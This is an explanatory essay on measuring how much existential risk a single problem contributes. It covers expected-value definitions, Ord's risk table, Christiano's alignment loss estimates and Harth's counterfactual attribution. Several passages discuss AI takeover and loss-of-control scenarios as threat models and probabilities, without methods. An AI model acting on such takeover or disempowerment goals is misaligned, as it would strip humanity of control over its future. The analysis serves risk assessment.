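# Attributing existential risk to single problems by counterfactual expected value

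## Existential risk and the expected value of the future

An existential risk is a risk of an event that would destroy humanity's long-term potential, either by killing everyone or by leaving the survivors without any real prospect of a good future. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). People who study these dangers often compare them by attributing a share of the total to a single problem, such as ten percent of existential risk. Such a share is hard to define because a catastrophe can have several causes, and a problem can do great harm without causing an existential catastrophe by itself. One proposal is to ask how much better the future would be, on average, if that problem alone were solved. This proposal depends on the concepts of existential catastrophe and expected value.

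### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The simplest definition equates existential catastrophe with human extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, grant that this is easy to understand but describe a case it handles badly. A totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It lasts for thousands of years, until ash from a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and nobody survives. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the eruption, even though the regime had done most of the damage long before and, once it was in place, something was bound to wipe out humanity.

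In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) adds further cases, including a nuclear war or pandemic after which a small population lives at subsistence level and advanced civilization never returns, and a change in climate that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support. She also points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever happens, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe, and that the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by an equally intelligent and sentient successor need not be a catastrophe.

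Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the concept, defined existential risk more broadly in 2013, as a risk that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic loss of "its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* gives a shorter definition, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Michael Aird notes in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020) that Ord has three outcomes in mind: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and an inescapable dystopia.

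The bar for existential risk is high. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord put the death toll of Covid above 25 million but said that the pandemic was not an existential risk. Dangers on that scale fall under a broader and looser term, global catastrophic risk, which *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* applies to anything that might seriously damage human well-being across the world.

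Under Bostrom's definition, the existential catastrophe in the volcano story occurs when the regime takes over, as most people would want. But the definition gives no clear answer if the regime leaves humanity a slight chance of escape. It seems wrong to deny that such a takeover is an existential catastrophe, since there is every reason to try to avoid it, but calling it one becomes awkward if humanity does escape, because then the loss was not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord trace the difficulty to treating potential as either present or absent, when it comes in degrees. They therefore propose defining an existential catastrophe as any event that destroys a large fraction of expected value.

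### Expected value

The expected value of the future is the average value of all the ways the future might go, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose there are only three possibilities: humanity flourishes, with a value of 100; survives but stagnates, with a value of 40; or dies out at once, with a value of 0. If their probabilities are 70, 20 and 10 percent, the expected value is 0.7 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.1 × 0 = 78. This number summarizes humanity's current prospects, and it changes as the probabilities change.

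Setting the zero point at immediate extinction follows Greaves, who equates the value of humanity's future with what the world would lose if humanity painlessly went extinct now. This lets us speak of losing half or nine tenths of the future's value without first deciding what would have zero value in some absolute sense.

Suppose a global dictatorship takes power and has a 1 percent chance of ever being overthrown, a case similar to one Greaves uses. Assume that life under the regime is worth 0 on the scale above and that its overthrow would restore the old prospects. The expected value drops from 78 to 0.01 × 78 = 0.78, a loss of 99 percent, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe even though escape is still possible. If the last chance of escape later disappears, the expected value falls from 0.78 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count this as a second existential catastrophe because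 it removes most of the remaining expected value (in this case, all of it). The second loss is much smaller than the first in points, 0.78 against 77.22, but slightly larger as a fraction of the expected value before each event, 100 percent against 99 percent.

Expected value can also jump upwards. If the 1 percent chance comes true and the regime falls, the expected value of the future becomes about a hundred times greater. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an existential eucatastrophe, after Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale, and give the origin of life as a probable past example. They call the chance of one "existential hope". In practice, risk and hope often overlap. Greaves considers a development that would make the future far better and is neither very likely nor very unlikely. Expected value would rise a great deal if it happened and fall a great deal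 if it didn't, so making it more probable both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope.

All of this leaves open what value is. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use the word for whatever we care about, which some readers found too loose. In the online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, one objected that the definition depends entirely on a vague word, so that for devout Christians, proof that their religion was a hoax might qualify as an existential catastrophe. One of the authors replied that they had deliberately left value subjective. Population ethics matters too. If the goodness of the world is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives, early extinction is an enormous loss, as Greaves assumes. She acknowledges that this assumption may not hold on views that count only effects on particular people or give strong priority to preventing suffering. Someone who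 holds such a view can still calculate expected values, but will get different ones.

### Judging before the event and after it

Greaves distinguishes *ex post* definitions, which judge an event by how things actually turn out, from *ex ante* definitions, which judge it by the prospects. On an *ex post* definition, an existential catastrophe is an event that in fact causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's value. People living just after the dictatorship took power could be only about 99 percent sure that they had witnessed one.

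The *ex post* approach also has some odd implications. Helping a stranger across the road changes, through a chain of accidents, which people are born in later generations. If one of them became a permanent dictator, the help would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves does not think this refutes the definition, since nobody could have foreseen the outcome and refusing to help might just as easily have led to a disaster. But to exclude such cases, a definition has to require that the loss be reasonably predictable, and it is then simpler to define catastrophe by expected value.

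Her *ex ante* version can be written compactly. Let V be the expected value of the future as things stand, V(C) its expected value supposing that event C happens, and V(X) its expected value supposing that humanity goes extinct at once. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

V − V(C) > α × (V − V(X)),

where α is some large fraction. Greaves suggests 90 percent but thinks 50 percent would be reasonable too, the concept itself being vague. In the example, V(X) is 0, and the dictatorship's loss of 77.22 exceeds 90 percent of 78, which is 70.2.

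The difficulty is that "supposing" that C happens can mean two things. One is to treat C as news and revise one's other beliefs to match, which is called conditioning. The other, which Greaves calls counterfactual imaging, is to suppose that something makes C happen while the past stays as it was. The two give different results in a case she calls Secret lock-in. A dictatorship has taken over the world, and only its inner circle knows that its technology makes it impossible to overthrow. Everyone else puts the chance of this at, say, 10 percent. Then humanity discovers the truth. For someone who conditions on the discovery, the probability of permanent dictatorship rises to nearly 100 percent, expected value falls sharply, and the discovery itself counts as an existential catastrophe. Under imaging the probability stays at 10 percent, because finding out about a lock-in does not cause one.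 Greaves prefers imaging for this reason, though she says that her argument is not watertight. The same choice arises for good events. If people learned that the world had solved some grave problem, conditioning would also raise their estimate of how well its institutions already worked. Imaging would not, because solving the problem does not by itself make the institutions better.

Expected value also depends on the choice of probabilities. Cotton-Barratt and Ord specify objective probabilities, so that bad news does not count as a catastrophe merely because it makes people more pessimistic. Greaves leans towards the probabilities that a person's evidence supports, and treats objective chances as a workable alternative.

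Her view is still close to Bostrom's and Ord's. If humanity's potential means the best future still possible, hardly anything could destroy it, since even the dictatorship with a 1 percent chance of escape leaves that future possible. Potential therefore has to account for how likely the good futures are, and she argues that losing potential then amounts to losing expected value.

### Total existential risk and Ord's table

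Total existential risk is the probability that any existential catastrophe happens, whatever its cause. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Total existential risk* explains that the concept lets people compare particular risks by their contribution to the total. The comparison assumes that the risks differ in probability but not in severity. This is usually reasonable, because permanent collapse may be somewhat better or worse than extinction, but both are incomparably worse than a future in which humanity fulfils its potential. The entry gives two exceptions. A catastrophe that filled the future with suffering would be much worse than extinction. And some risks are more likely to strike in worlds where the future would otherwise have been very valuable. AI is the obvious example, because the technology that might cause the catastrophe might also bring humanity closer to its potential.

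The best-known attempt to divide total risk among named sources is a table in *The Precipice* (2020). It gives Ord's personal estimates of the chance that each source will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. Aird discusses most of the entries, and AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports his estimate of the total risk.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years (2020) |
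|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks of human origin | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks of human origin (dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology and others) | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total existential risk | about 1 in 6 |

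Unaligned AI means, roughly, powerful AI whose goals conflict with those of humanity. Ord's estimates are too rough to give precise shares of existential risk. Dividing AI's 1 in 10 by the total of 1 in 6 would attribute 60 percent of the risk to AI, and the same calculation would attribute 20 percent to engineered pandemics. But the rows above add up to about 19 percent, somewhat more than 1 in 6, and Ord warns that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Aird finds even this surprisingly confident, and thinks that doubt about the order of magnitude may still be appropriate. He also cannot tell what the AI row covers. Ord mostly discusses a system that seizes control against its makers' wishes, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and a slow drift of power to machines, and he does not say whether the 1 in 10 includes them.

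In the 2024 talk, Ord repeated his estimates for AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change without updating them, explaining that they were rounded and that "none of them have moved that far". He thought nuclear risk had risen because of the invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of the last arms control treaty between the United States and Russia, and a collapse in funding for work on arms reduction. For pandemics and AI, he saw many changes but no clear direction.

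Ord gave two separate reasons why climate risk was down. Efforts to limit climate change had put emissions on a lower path, which made the world safer. Scientists had also narrowed the likely range for the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which showed that the danger of extreme warming had always been smaller than they had thought.

In the interview *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), he called the case for existential risk from AI "certainly less speculative now" than when he wrote the book. In July 2026 he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that his median date for AI capable of taking over the world was 2038. Other people's estimates vary widely. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) attributes to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, a 25 percent estimate for human extinction within a few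 decades. It also cites an expert forecast of 2 percent for an AI-related catastrophe by 2050.

The table also has a more basic problem that better estimates would not fix. It has one row per source, but a catastrophe may have more than one source. In an example from the writer Rafael Harth, a nuclear war weakens civilization without ending it, and an extremist group then destroys it with an engineered virus. In the story of the regime and the volcano, it seemed right to blame the earlier event because the regime had already destroyed nearly everything of value in the future. In Harth's example, humanity might have recovered from the war without the virus, and might have survived the virus without the war. It is therefore unclear whether the risk of such a sequence belongs in the row for nuclear war, in the row for engineered pandemics, or partly in each.

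## The counterfactual measure of a problem's cost

In August 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano told AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, that he put AI alignment at "like 10% doominess" (*Conversation with Paul Christiano*). Alignment is the task of building AI that tries to do what people want it to do. When an interviewer asked what doominess meant, Christiano explained that, because humanity fails to align AI, the future is 10 percent worse in expectation than it would otherwise be. This estimate did not require him to sort catastrophes by source.

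The counterfactual measure compares two expected values. V is the expected value of the future as things stand, including the uncertainty about whether anyone will solve alignment in time. V_i is the expected value of a solved world, a hypothetical world like ours except that people have solved problem i. The problem's cost is V_i − V, whether the harm would come as a single disaster, as one link in a chain of disasters or as a slow decline.

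Christiano told the interviewers that he had made the number up, that the true figure was below 50 percent, and that it was probably above 10 percent if advanced AI came soon. The number covered only a narrow version of the alignment problem and left out most of what people usually fear from AI. In 2021 he told Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, that failure to align AI made the future perhaps 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation, a slightly higher range than before. He added that he drew no sharp line between drastic and moderate losses, and often thought about the expected fraction of humanity's potential that would be lost.

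### Loss share and point gain

"Ten percent worse" needs a denominator, and there are two natural choices. The loss share compares the gap with the value of the solved world:

loss share = (V_i − V) / V_i.

The point gain compares the same gap with V_max, the value of the best achievable future:

point gain = (V_i − V) / V_max.

Suppose that V_max is 100, that the future as things stand is worth 54, and that it would be worth 60 if people solved alignment. The gap is 6, so the loss share is 6/60, or 10 percent, and the point gain is 6/100, or 6 percentage points of the best achievable value. The two would be equal only if solving alignment were enough to secure the best achievable future, but in this example the solved world still falls 40 points short.

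Christiano's 2019 wording fits the loss share, because he compared the future with what it "would otherwise be". His 2021 remarks are less clear. "10% or 20% worse" again suggests the loss share, but his mention of a fraction of humanity's potential sounds more like the point gain. The choice matters when the future would be much worse than the best one even with the problem solved. If the best future is worth 100 points, the future with alignment solved is worth 60, and the alignment problem reduces that to 50, then the point gain is 10 points but the loss share is 10/60, about 17 percent.

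A third percentage is easy to confuse with these. Going from 54 to 60 is an improvement of 11 percent, because the denominator is now 54. So if a problem makes the future 10 percent worse, solving it would make the future 11 percent better. The difference is much larger for large losses. If a problem makes the future 90 percent worse, solving it would make the future ten times as good.

For a given present value V, loss share and point gain always rank problems in the same order, since both rise as V_i rises. But how much more one problem matters than another depends on which measure is used. If solving a different problem would raise the value of the future from 54 to 90, its point gain would be 36, six times that of alignment, but its loss share would be 40 percent, four times that of alignment. Point gain is the better measure for choosing between the two problems because it puts both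 improvements on the same scale.

Both measures also depend on where the scale begins and ends. Greaves's definition sets immediate extinction at zero, so a loss of 100 percent is as bad as dying out now. Moving the zero point down by 20 would turn 54 and 60 into 74 and 80, and the loss share would fall from 10 to 7.5 percent although nothing in the world had changed. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, by the philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell, sets the top of the scale at the 99.99th centile of a person's probability distribution over how valuable the future will be. This keeps the most extreme possibilities from setting the scale.

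### How likely failure is and how much it destroys

Filan asked whether the 10 to 20 percent figure assumed that humanity had definitely failed to align AI, or already accounted for the chance of success. Christiano said it was unconditional. If humanity failed at alignment as badly as possible, he expected a drop close to 100 percent, though he thought the result would probably not be quite as bad as a barren Earth.

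The two figures are connected by a short formula. Let f be the probability of failure, and let d be the fraction of the solved world's value that failure destroys. With probability 1 − f the future is worth V_i, and with probability f it is worth only (1 − d) × V_i. The expected value is therefore

V = (1 − f) × V_i + f × (1 − d) × V_i = (1 − f × d) × V_i,

and the loss share is f × d. If failure has a probability of 12.5 percent and destroys 80 percent of the value, the loss share is 12.5% × 80% = 10%. In the example above, failure would reduce the value of the future from 60 to 12, and the average is 0.875 × 60 + 0.125 × 12 = 54.

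Many combinations of probability and d give the same loss share. A 10 percent chance of losing everything, a 50 percent chance of losing a fifth, and the certainty of losing a tenth all have a loss share of 10 percent. The fraction d can exceed 100 percent, because some futures are worse than extinction. If failure turned a future worth 60 into one worth −60, d would be 200 percent, and a 5 percent chance of failure would give a loss share of 10 percent.

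Failure can also be partial. Christiano described to Filan a future that ends as a compromise between what people want and what the machines want, traditionally illustrated by a pointless goal such as making paperclips. The compromise may leave people with almost nothing if the machines are much more competent, but it could also leave them with more. To account for this, one can multiply the probability of each kind of failure by the damage it does and add the results. A 5 percent chance of losing everything and a 25 percent chance of losing a fifth contribute 5 percentage points each, again making 10 percent. Someone who heard only about the 30 percent chance of failure would think the situation much worse than this, or much better if they heard only about the 5 percent chance of total loss.

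Most of the reasons for optimism that Christiano gave in 2019 concern f. He called them saving throws, after the dice rolls that let a player in some games escape disaster. There may be no serious problem, though he put the odds that there was one at about two to one. If there is a problem, people may cope with it by ordinary trial and error, or researchers may solve it on paper in advance. If neither happens, people may still decline to build machines that would destroy everything they value.

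Suppose the chance of a real problem is two thirds and each of the three remaining saving throws fails half the time. If they fail independently, the probability of failure is 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or about 8 percent. If they always fail together, it is 2/3 × 1/2, or about 33 percent. Christiano expected some correlation, since a society too incompetent to solve the problem is also more likely to fail to coordinate. But he also thought that partial success in one area can make up for weakness in another, which has the opposite effect. The size of f therefore depends heavily on how the saving throws interact, and no one has good data on that.

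His last reason for optimism concerns d. He said in 2019 that even unaligned AI is "probably not that bad", although he added that this contributed little to his estimate. This seems to conflict with the drop of nearly 100 percent that he described two years later. The statements are compatible if the earlier one covers unaligned AI of every kind and the later one covers only the worst failures. He may also have changed his mind, or the numbers may just be imprecise, since he warned the interviewers in 2019 that he would give different figures if they asked again.

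### When an expected loss equals a probability

A 10 percent expected loss is the same as a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if every catastrophe leaves nothing of value and every other outcome is equally good, but the two can otherwise differ. Suppose that alignment failure has a 10 percent chance of destroying everything, that all other dangers together have an independent 20 percent chance of doing so, and that every future without a catastrophe is worth 100. The current expected value is 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72. If alignment were solved, it would be 0.8 × 100 = 80. The loss share is 8/80 = 10 percent, which is the probability that alignment failure destroys everything.

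Solving alignment would reduce total existential risk from 28 to 20 percent, a point gain of 8. That reduction is 29 percent of the original total. The same facts support all three figures, and "AI accounts for 10 percent of existential risk" is at best a loose description of the first.

These equalities fail if a catastrophe leaves some of the future's value intact. One example is permanent disempowerment, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes from both extinction and the collapse of civilization. Humanity loses any meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilization, with no realistic way of regaining it, but may survive and even prosper. Whether this destroys nearly all the future's value or only part of it depends on how valuable human self-government is and on what the new rulers do with the rest of the universe. If such an outcome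 had a probability of 20 percent and destroyed half the value, it would contribute 10 percentage points to the loss share.

Human extinction may not eliminate all of the future's expected value. MacAskill and Trammell point out that if other animals survived, another species might evolve intelligence and build a civilization in the hundreds of millions of years that the Earth will remain habitable. They consider this more likely than not if only *Homo sapiens* disappears. On their view, a pandemic that killed only humans might destroy less expected value than a disaster that sterilized the planet. That depends on whether the successors would create anything as valuable, and there is hardly any evidence about whether they would.

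An expected loss can differ from a probability even when the catastrophe leaves nothing, if the danger is concentrated in worlds whose future would have been unusually bad or unusually good. In Forethought's example of the first kind, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2 percent risk of existential catastrophe and achieves 19 percent of the best feasible value if it survives. A badly run world has a 38 percent risk and achieves only 1 percent if it survives. Averaged over the two cases, the risk is 20 percent and a surviving world achieves 10 percent of the best feasible value.

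A world that would have suffered a catastrophe has a 38/(38 + 2) = 95 percent probability of being badly run. The average value of these worlds is therefore only 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 19 = 1.9 points, and eliminating the risk is worth 20% × 1.9 = 0.38 points. Using the average value of all worlds instead would give 20% × 10% = 2 points, which is too high because badly run worlds are more likely to suffer a catastrophe. Eliminating the risk would raise the expected value of the future from 9.62 to 10, so the loss share is 3.8 percent, less than a fifth of the probability of catastrophe.

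If the two risks are swapped, so that the well-run world faces the 38 percent, the average risk stays the same and the loss share is about 36 percent. MacAskill and Trammell mention a reason why AI might partly resemble this case. If people could get far more capability out of the same computing power than they do today, dangerous AI would arrive faster and a takeover would be more likely, but a civilization that survived could also produce more value with its computers. On balance they find the argument about badly run worlds stronger, though they call the matter debatable. Turning a probability of catastrophe into a loss therefore requires knowing what the endangered worlds would otherwise have been like.

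### Losing the future by surviving badly

The largest losses of expected value may come from things that people wouldn't call catastrophes. MacAskill develops this idea in a series of essays that begins with Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025). He divides improving the long-term future into surviving, which means avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, and flourishing, which means making the future better if humanity survives. If S is the probability of surviving and F is the average value of a surviving future as a fraction of the best feasible one, the expected value of the future is approximately S × F.

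For illustration, he sets S at 80 percent and F at 10 percent, which are close to his own views. The expected value is then 8 points out of 100. Making survival certain would raise it to 10, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F from just 10 to 12.5 percent would add as much expected value as making survival certain.

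The table gives this case and three others from the same work, with the loss shares that follow from them. The gains are in percentage points of the best feasible value.

| Chance of surviving (S) | Value if humanity survives (F) | Loss share of not surviving | Gain from certain survival | Loss share of not flourishing | Gain from full flourishing | Ratio of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
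| 65% | 50% | 35% | 17.5 | 50% | 32.5 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 20% | 2 | 90% | 72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 5% | 0.25 | 95% | 90.25 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 1% | 0.01 | 99% | 98.01 | 9,801 |

In this model the loss share of not surviving is 1 − S, the probability of catastrophe, however good or bad the surviving futures are, but the point gain shrinks as those futures get worse. The 10 percent loss share that Christiano estimates for alignment is worth 6 points if the solved world achieves 60 percent of the best feasible value, but only 1 point if it achieves 10 percent. Christiano told Filan that alignment accounts for a minority of the ways humanity falls short of its potential, and by MacAskill's numbers it would be a very small minority.

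The first row shows that the comparison is sensitive to F. If surviving futures achieve half of what is possible, flourishing has less than twice the scale of survival. MacAskill argues for much lower values on the grounds that a truly great future is a narrow target that later generations are unlikely to home in on. A reader who expects most prosperous and free civilizations to be nearly as good as possible will reject those values, and therefore most of the difference in scale. The comparison is also between a fairly definite set of disasters and everything else that could make the future worse than the best. "Not flourishing" includes bad values, unjust institutions and wasted resources, so a large part of its loss share comes from how much the label covers, and nobody could solve it as they might solve a technical problem.

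Scale alone also doesn't determine what people should work on. MacAskill and Trammell guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival but also 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on, so the two roughly cancel out. They think the difficulty of making progress is the most likely reason for their case to fail.

The boundary between survival and flourishing is another problem. A future under misaligned AI is very unlikely to be worth exactly nothing, so if only zero-value futures counted as failures to survive, preventing an AI takeover would count as work on flourishing. To avoid this, MacAskill and Trammell count humanity as having failed to survive when something has almost guaranteed a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero. A takeover that left a future worth 0.05 points would then fall under survival, but one that left a future worth 5 points would not, even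 though it would destroy half the expected value if the average surviving future were worth only 10 points. Measuring expected losses avoids the need for a boundary because each takeover counts for the value it destroys.

### Christiano's estimates since 2021

Christiano's most recent figures are much more alarming, but they measure something else. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026), who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three years. As in 2019, he presented the numbers as statements of his beliefs and did not claim to have derived them from a model.

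By November his estimate had risen. He told Dwarkesh Patel in the podcast episode *Paul Christiano* (2026) that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10 percent if developers proceeded at full speed without precautions. He also thought there was perhaps a one in three chance that the current path would lead to superintelligence, AI much better than humans at almost everything, within a year. His reasons included the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026).

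He gave two further numbers in a lecture in Toronto that month. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*, quotes him as saying that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would make a takeover "something like a coin flip". This conditional probability is higher than his overall estimate because he expects developers to take at least some precautions. He also said there was maybe a 20 percent chance that misalignment would disrupt ordinary people's lives within a year. That figure covers collateral damage as well as people being killed or enslaved, so it includes events from which humanity could recover.

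None of these figures is a loss of expected value, so the 10 percent for a single year in 2026 can't be compared directly with the 10 percent from 2019, but the formula allows a rough comparison. If a catastrophic loss of control destroys between 80 and 100 percent of the future's value, the 15 percent risk over three years corresponds to a loss share of 12 to 15 percent. The next three years alone would account for a loss within Christiano's 2021 range, which had no time limit. His overall loss share must therefore have risen well above 10 percent, unless he now thinks that a takeover would destroy much less than he supposed in 2021 or that nearly all the danger falls within three years. The conversion ignores any difference between the worlds that lose control and the others, and it equates loss of control with alignment failure, though the two only partly overlap.

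### The choice between probabilities and expected losses

The main advantage of expected losses is that they require no line between catastrophe and success. A commenter on *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* describes a future that fits on neither side of such a line. Humanity has a 10 percent chance of lasting utopia and a 90 percent chance of a thousand years under a tyrant, "Cyber-Caligula", after which the draw is repeated. People shouldn't hurry towards this future, but it isn't irreversibly ruined, since utopia will almost certainly come in the end. Anyone estimating its probability of existential catastrophe has to choose either 0 or 90 percent, or invent a third category.

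One can calculate the expected loss from the tyranny. On average the dice fall badly nine times before utopia arrives, so the tyranny lasts nine thousand years. If those years are worth nothing and the whole future would otherwise have been a million equally good years, the loss is 0.9 percent. The same calculation would work for tyrannies that last longer, do more damage or have a smaller chance of ending, and the loss would not jump suddenly at the point where they become permanent.

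Expected losses also better reflect what is at stake in a decision. Two projects might each reduce the probability of existential catastrophe by one percentage point, one by preventing futures worth almost nothing and the other by preventing futures half as good as they could have been. The first would be more useful, but comparing the probabilities alone would not show this. It would also leave out the value of improving futures in which no catastrophe happens, which could be the most valuable thing to do.

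The tyranny example can also be used against the measure. Many people will find it absurd to assign less than 1 percent to a 90 percent chance of a thousand years of oppression. The measure does this because a thousand years is a tiny part of a million, and the lives of everyone now alive are an even smaller part. Most people who ask about the risk from AI want to know whether they and their children will be safe. They need the probability that most people will die rather than an expected loss over the whole future.

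Expected losses require judgments of value that many probabilities don't. Two people can agree that humanity has a 20 percent chance of living on in comfort under the rule of machines and still give loss shares of 18 and 4 percent, because one thinks such a future has lost 90 percent of its value and the other thinks 20 percent. If they report only their loss shares, they seem to disagree about AI. Estimates of the probability of extinction avoid this confusion, but estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe, as Bostrom and Ord define it, avoid much less of it because the forecaster still has to decide in which futures humanity's potential has been lost.

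Estimates of counterfactual expected value are also harder to check than forecasts of events. Christiano's 4 percent for a loss of control within a year concerns an event that will or will not happen by a given date. Over many such forecasts, observers can compare a person's probabilities with what occurred, although nobody would be left to do this if a forecast of human extinction came true. No observation can reveal the expected value of the future, or of a hypothetical future in which people had solved alignment. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to find out whose estimates deserve trust, but it matters less if the aim is to make an assumption explicit so that others can argue with it.

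A single loss share also equates the certain loss of a tenth of the future with a 10 percent chance of losing all of it. Expected value theory recommends this, but many people would do more to avoid the gamble. The two situations also call for different precautions, since the certain loss involves a lasting defect to repair, while the gamble mostly requires preventing an event that will probably not happen.

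The public is likely to hear any such figure as a probability. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that inside an AI laboratory, a 10 percent "p(doom)", slang for the probability of disaster from AI, can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. In ordinary life, hardly anyone would accept such a risk from a plane or a drug. Christiano's 10 percent doominess is open to a further misunderstanding because it is not a probability of disaster.

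Stating f and d separately resolves much of the dispute. "A 12.5 percent chance of losing 80 percent of the future's value" is only slightly longer than "10 percent worse in expectation", but it gives the public a probability and still lets philosophers calculate the expected loss. Anyone who values the outcome differently can replace the 80 percent with their own number.

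## Counting by cause and counting by difference made

There are two ways to measure how much existential risk comes from a problem such as nuclear war. The first, attribution by cause, is to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe that people would recognize as a nuclear war. The second is to estimate how far total existential risk would fall if people solved the problem, which applies the counterfactual measure to probabilities instead of expected values. The second way ranks problems in the same order as expected value would, provided that all existential catastrophes are about equally bad and strike worlds with similar prospects.

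The two numbers can differ in either direction. A problem that rarely destroys civilization by itself may make other disasters more likely, so solving it would remove more risk than the problem causes directly. Solving a problem can also remove less risk than it causes directly, because something else would have destroyed some of the worlds saved. Suppose that wars end civilization in 10 percent of possible futures, and that in half of those futures, people would have lost control of AI later if the wars had been prevented. Attribution by cause assigns war 10 percentage points of risk, but preventing the wars would lower the total by only 5.

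### Existential risk as a single category

In 2020, Rafael Harth argued that a problem matters only to the extent that it adds to total existential risk, either directly or by making another disaster more likely. His argument starts from the definition of existential risk as the probability that humanity loses its long-term potential. Under this definition, an outcome counts because of how much is lost, whatever the cause. People therefore have reason to reduce the total, but not to reduce "climate risk" or "nuclear risk" for its own sake.

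Harth illustrated this with invented numbers. Climate change has a 1 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe directly. Nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities cools the Earth until the survivors freeze or starve, has a 25 percent chance, and 9 of those 25 points exist only because climate change makes nuclear war more likely. If these are the only dangers and at most one of them strikes, there are four possible situations:

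| Problems solved | Direct climate catastrophe | Nuclear winter | Total existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 25% | 26% |
| Climate change | 0% | 16% | 16% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Attribution by cause assigns climate change 1 point of risk. Solving it would lower the total risk by 10 points, and Harth held that this second number is the one to use when deciding how much climate change matters.

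He conceded that the number depends on whether people solve nuclear war first. If they did, solving climate change would gain only 1 point. Nobody has solved nuclear war, so for now the gain is 10. A problem's contribution is therefore not a fixed property of that problem. This also raises the question of whether such contributions add up to the total, which needs separate treatment.

A commenter found the example strange because it was hard to imagine a solution to climate change that would also reduce the danger of nuclear winter, short of "weather magic" that let people adjust the climate at will. Harth replied that climate change may cause refugee crises, which may damage international relations and make nuclear war more likely. Part of the confusion was that nuclear winter is also a change in the climate caused by humans. The two eventually agreed that the risk from climate change should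 include its direct effects and the wars it provokes, but not the cooling after a nuclear war. Attribution by cause has trouble with this case because "climate change" can describe both warming from carbon emissions and nuclear winter. Counting by difference made avoids this problem because cutting carbon emissions would do nothing about the smoke from burning cities that causes nuclear winter.

Harth thought that realistic numbers might follow a similar pattern. He would not find it obviously unreasonable to say that climate change contributed half a point of existential risk directly and 5 points by raising the risks from AI, bioterrorism and nuclear winter. Most of its contribution would then come from political instability, and attribution by cause would list that part under other headings.

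One objection to Harth's approach is that direct effects are easier to study. Scientists can model how much of the Earth would become uninhabitable at a given temperature, but nobody has a good model of how a failed harvest affects nuclear strategy. Researchers therefore have a reason to start with direct effects, but this does not make indirect effects less important. Harth claimed that an indirect contribution matters roughly as much as a direct contribution of the same size. In his example, even a careful researcher who studied only the direct effects would find one tenth of climate change's contribution.

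A more serious problem is that effects far down a causal chain may be impossible to trace. Thousands of decisions lie between a drought and a nuclear launch, and some could just as well go the other way. Harth answered that nobody has shown these effects to be negligible. That is enough to reject an estimate that implicitly sets them to zero, but it doesn't supply a better number. If no one can follow the chain, 9 points is as much a guess as 0.9, and even the direction of the effect may be uncertain. His argument is much stronger as an account of what people should try to estimate than as evidence that climate change, or anything else, has large indirect effects.

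Climate researchers have made similar points. Kemp (2023) thinks the question "Is climate change an existential threat?" makes little sense, and notes that climate change is hard to disentangle from other ecological pressures. *Assessing Climate Change's Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk* (2021) proposes a framework for studying that contribution, including indirect and systemic effects. The same dispute has arisen over nuclear weapons. A commenter on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* objected that asking whether today's arsenals could cause extinction misses most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons, which comes from their contribution to other extinction risks and to permanent, terrible regimes. The reply was that near-term extinction is also only part of the existential risk from AI.

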